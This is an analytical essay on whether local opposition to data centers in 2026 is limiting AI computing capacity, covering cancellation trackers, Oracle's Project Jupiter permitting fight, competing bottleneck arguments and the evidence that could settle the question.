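Experts disagree about which constraint matters most. In May, Moody's considered chip shortages more pressing than local opposition. Freed is confident that developers can find power and worries more about the supply of electricians and electrical equipment. Hispa writes that power connections and local approval, rather than money, now decide which projects go ahead. But according to Christian, the *Financial Times* reported in October that high interest rates and unsteady bond markets were threatening projects. These views partly reflect who is speaking, because a hyperscaler can borrow on better terms than a new developer.

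Trackers that count failures from every cause seem to miss many cases. The research firm RegLayer counted 47 large projects that had fallen through in 2026 by late October, according to Christian. Heatmap Pro and Relae had already attributed 36 cancellations to opposition in two quarters of the year, 20 in the first and 16 in the third. Those 36 would be most of RegLayer's total, probably because failures from other causes are harder to see. When a lender refuses to finance a project, there is no public hearing, and the developer has good reason to keep quiet. Sightline's database listed nine cancelled projects in February, according to Axios, fewer than half of the 25 that Heatmap Pro had attributed to opposition in 2025 alone.

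Data Center Watch cautioned against blaming opposition alone. It listed infrastructure, utilities, incentives, regulation and the wider market as other causes, and advised readers to assess each project individually.

### Project Jupiter

Project Jupiter, a $165 billion campus that Oracle plans to use in Doña Ana County, New Mexico, shows how hard it can be to separate the causes. Unlike most cancelled proposals, it had a tenant and funding. Oracle told investors in June 2026 that it expected the campus to be ready for its customer in the first half of 2027, but Knuhtsen and colleagues expect the first power in 2029.

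The campus was to run on its own two gas plants. The developer asked state regulators to cap each plant's nitrogen oxide emissions at just under 250 tons a year, because stricter rules apply above that level. The regulators replied that one plant could emit up to 521 tons and the other up to 388. They received about 7,155 public comments, ordered a hearing and postponed their decision by three months. In April 2026, Oracle withdrew the turbine applications and proposed fuel cells, which would emit about 37 tons.

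The fuel cells still needed gas, but a state agency refused to let the pipeline cross public land. Federal regulators then objected that the state's historic preservation office had not approved the pipeline, and in May they began a full review.

Opponents slowed every step, according to Knuhtsen and colleagues, but the project also had an ambitious permit strategy and no pipeline. A tracker could reasonably attribute the delay to power, permits or opposition. The same ambiguity affects all the lists of causes above. Residents also fight power lines, substations and gas plants, so opposition causes some of the delay that analysts blame on power.

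### If approved sites are the bottleneck

Local opposition may now be limiting AI computing because data centers have little spare capacity. Vacancy is 1.4%, so a company that loses a site can't easily rent space elsewhere. AI companies want more computing power than they can get, and Lichtenberg describes OpenAI and Anthropic as unable to meet existing demand. In this market, a one-year delay to a 500 MW campus leaves AI companies with 500 MW less capacity for that year.

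Developers can't easily replace a good site because moving to another county may mean restarting the wait for electricity. CBRE now considers community engagement a constraint "on par with power procurement". Morgan Stanley sees the main political obstacle as an accumulation of local decisions that Washington can't control, according to Fortune (2026). The bank projects that American data centers will be 38 GW short of power between 2026 and 2028, though much of that shortfall would exist without local opposition.

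Local governments adopted 173 moratoriums in June 2026, compared with 8 in June 2025, according to a survey by Michael Bommarito that Davis and Olson cite. Opposition has also reached places that matter more to the industry. Hillsboro, Oregon, one of CBRE's eight primary markets, has since paused new and expanded data centers, and New York's order has delayed nearly 1 GW. Knuhtsen and colleagues, writing in June before Hillsboro's pause, dismissed moratoriums as falling mostly on places where nobody was about to build, which was a fair description of the rural Indiana counties they named.

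Texas could matter far more, because developers have planned over 96 GW of capacity there. The state's audit of grid connections is already adding months to projects. Herrera (2026), in *After the midterms, Big Tech's AI data center problem*, expects the Democrats' victories to change the politics of data centers in Texas too. Many developers see Texas as their fallback, so if building there becomes difficult, they will be much less able to avoid opposition elsewhere by relocating.

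### If something else is the bottleneck

The opposing case is that refusals mostly change where data centers are built and how much they cost. A data center needs chips, equipment, power and a site, and the scarcest of these limits how much can be built. Suppose manufacturers can supply enough chips in a year to fill 20 GW of data centers, and approved sites with power have room for 25 GW. If residents block 3 GW, companies can still install every chip. If residents block 8 GW, there is room for only 17 GW, and 3 GW worth of chips can't be installed. Opposition therefore doesn't reduce total computing until sites become the scarcest input, after which each additional gigawatt blocked reduces the total by a gigawatt.

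Knuhtsen and colleagues believe the industry is still well short of that point. They argue that nearly all cancelled projects had no equipment on order and no grid agreement, so cancelling them doesn't free up transformers or leave chips idle. When a more advanced project fails, the next customer in line takes its equipment. This also explains how spending and cancellations could both reach records in the same year. Industrial Info Resources, which tracks projects regardless of what stops them, likewise found in its October article *U.S. Data Center Construction Starts Still Soaring* that construction starts kept rising despite the cancellations and moratoriums.

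On this view, opposition mainly affects prices. Asking rents for blocks of more than 10 MW rose by 6.7% in the first half of 2026, and by 19% in New York and New Jersey. Sites that already have zoning and power become more valuable, which helps established companies and hurts newcomers. Developers may also spend more on sound barriers, water systems or payments to towns. But AI companies can probably afford these higher costs. If a company divides its spending as Google does, a 10% rise in the cost of its buildings adds only 3.5% to its total spending. Higher rents don't prove that opposition caused the shortage, however, since strong demand would raise them too.

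Davis and Olson's description of "isolated bottlenecks" seems about right for 2026 and 2027. Companies had already secured most of the sites they needed, and the delays that analysts have documented at advanced projects usually had several causes.

The outlook for 2028 and after is much less certain. At $12 million per megawatt, Heatmap's third-quarter total of about $130 billion is roughly 11 GW. If that pace lasted a year and 10% to 35% of the projects would otherwise have opened, opponents would remove 4 to 15 GW of future capacity a year, before counting any that relocates. 451 Research's forecast implies growth of about 21 GW a year, so even the middle of that range would be a serious loss. The pace may not last, since the Digital Gateway alone could account for most of the quarter's value, but the estimate is large enough that a small effect today is weak evidence of a small effect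 in 2028.

### What would settle it

The most useful evidence would be a list of every large data center that sought local approval in a given year, such as 2024, including those that nobody protested. Researchers would record each project's tenant, capacity and place in line for power, then track both the site and the tenant. If a hyperscaler was refused 300 MW in one county and opened 300 MW in another six months later than planned, the refusal delayed that capacity by six months. Confidentiality agreements often hide the tenant, however, so outsiders can't tell a relocated project from a new one.

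Comparing projects that narrowly won or lost local votes would be fairer than comparing all approved projects with all refused ones. Projects rejected 5–0 may have been weak from the start, but those rejected 3–2 are probably similar to those approved 3–2, such as Province Group's in Powhatan County, Virginia. With enough close votes, researchers could compare how much capacity the two groups of developers had running three years later, at any location. If the developers who lost had caught up, relocation would be the better explanation.

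Land prices could show sooner whether local opposition is slowing the build-out. If local permission is scarce, land with both power and zoning approval should sell for much more than similar land that has power but still needs local approval, and the gap should widen as refusals increase. If the gap stays small while the price of all land with a grid connection rises sharply, power is the main constraint.

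The hyperscalers could answer part of the question by disclosing how many of their chips are waiting for a data center and why each building is delayed. A growing number of waiting chips would show that data centers had become the bottleneck. The reasons would show how often the delays were caused by a county board's decision rather than, for example, the late delivery of a transformer.
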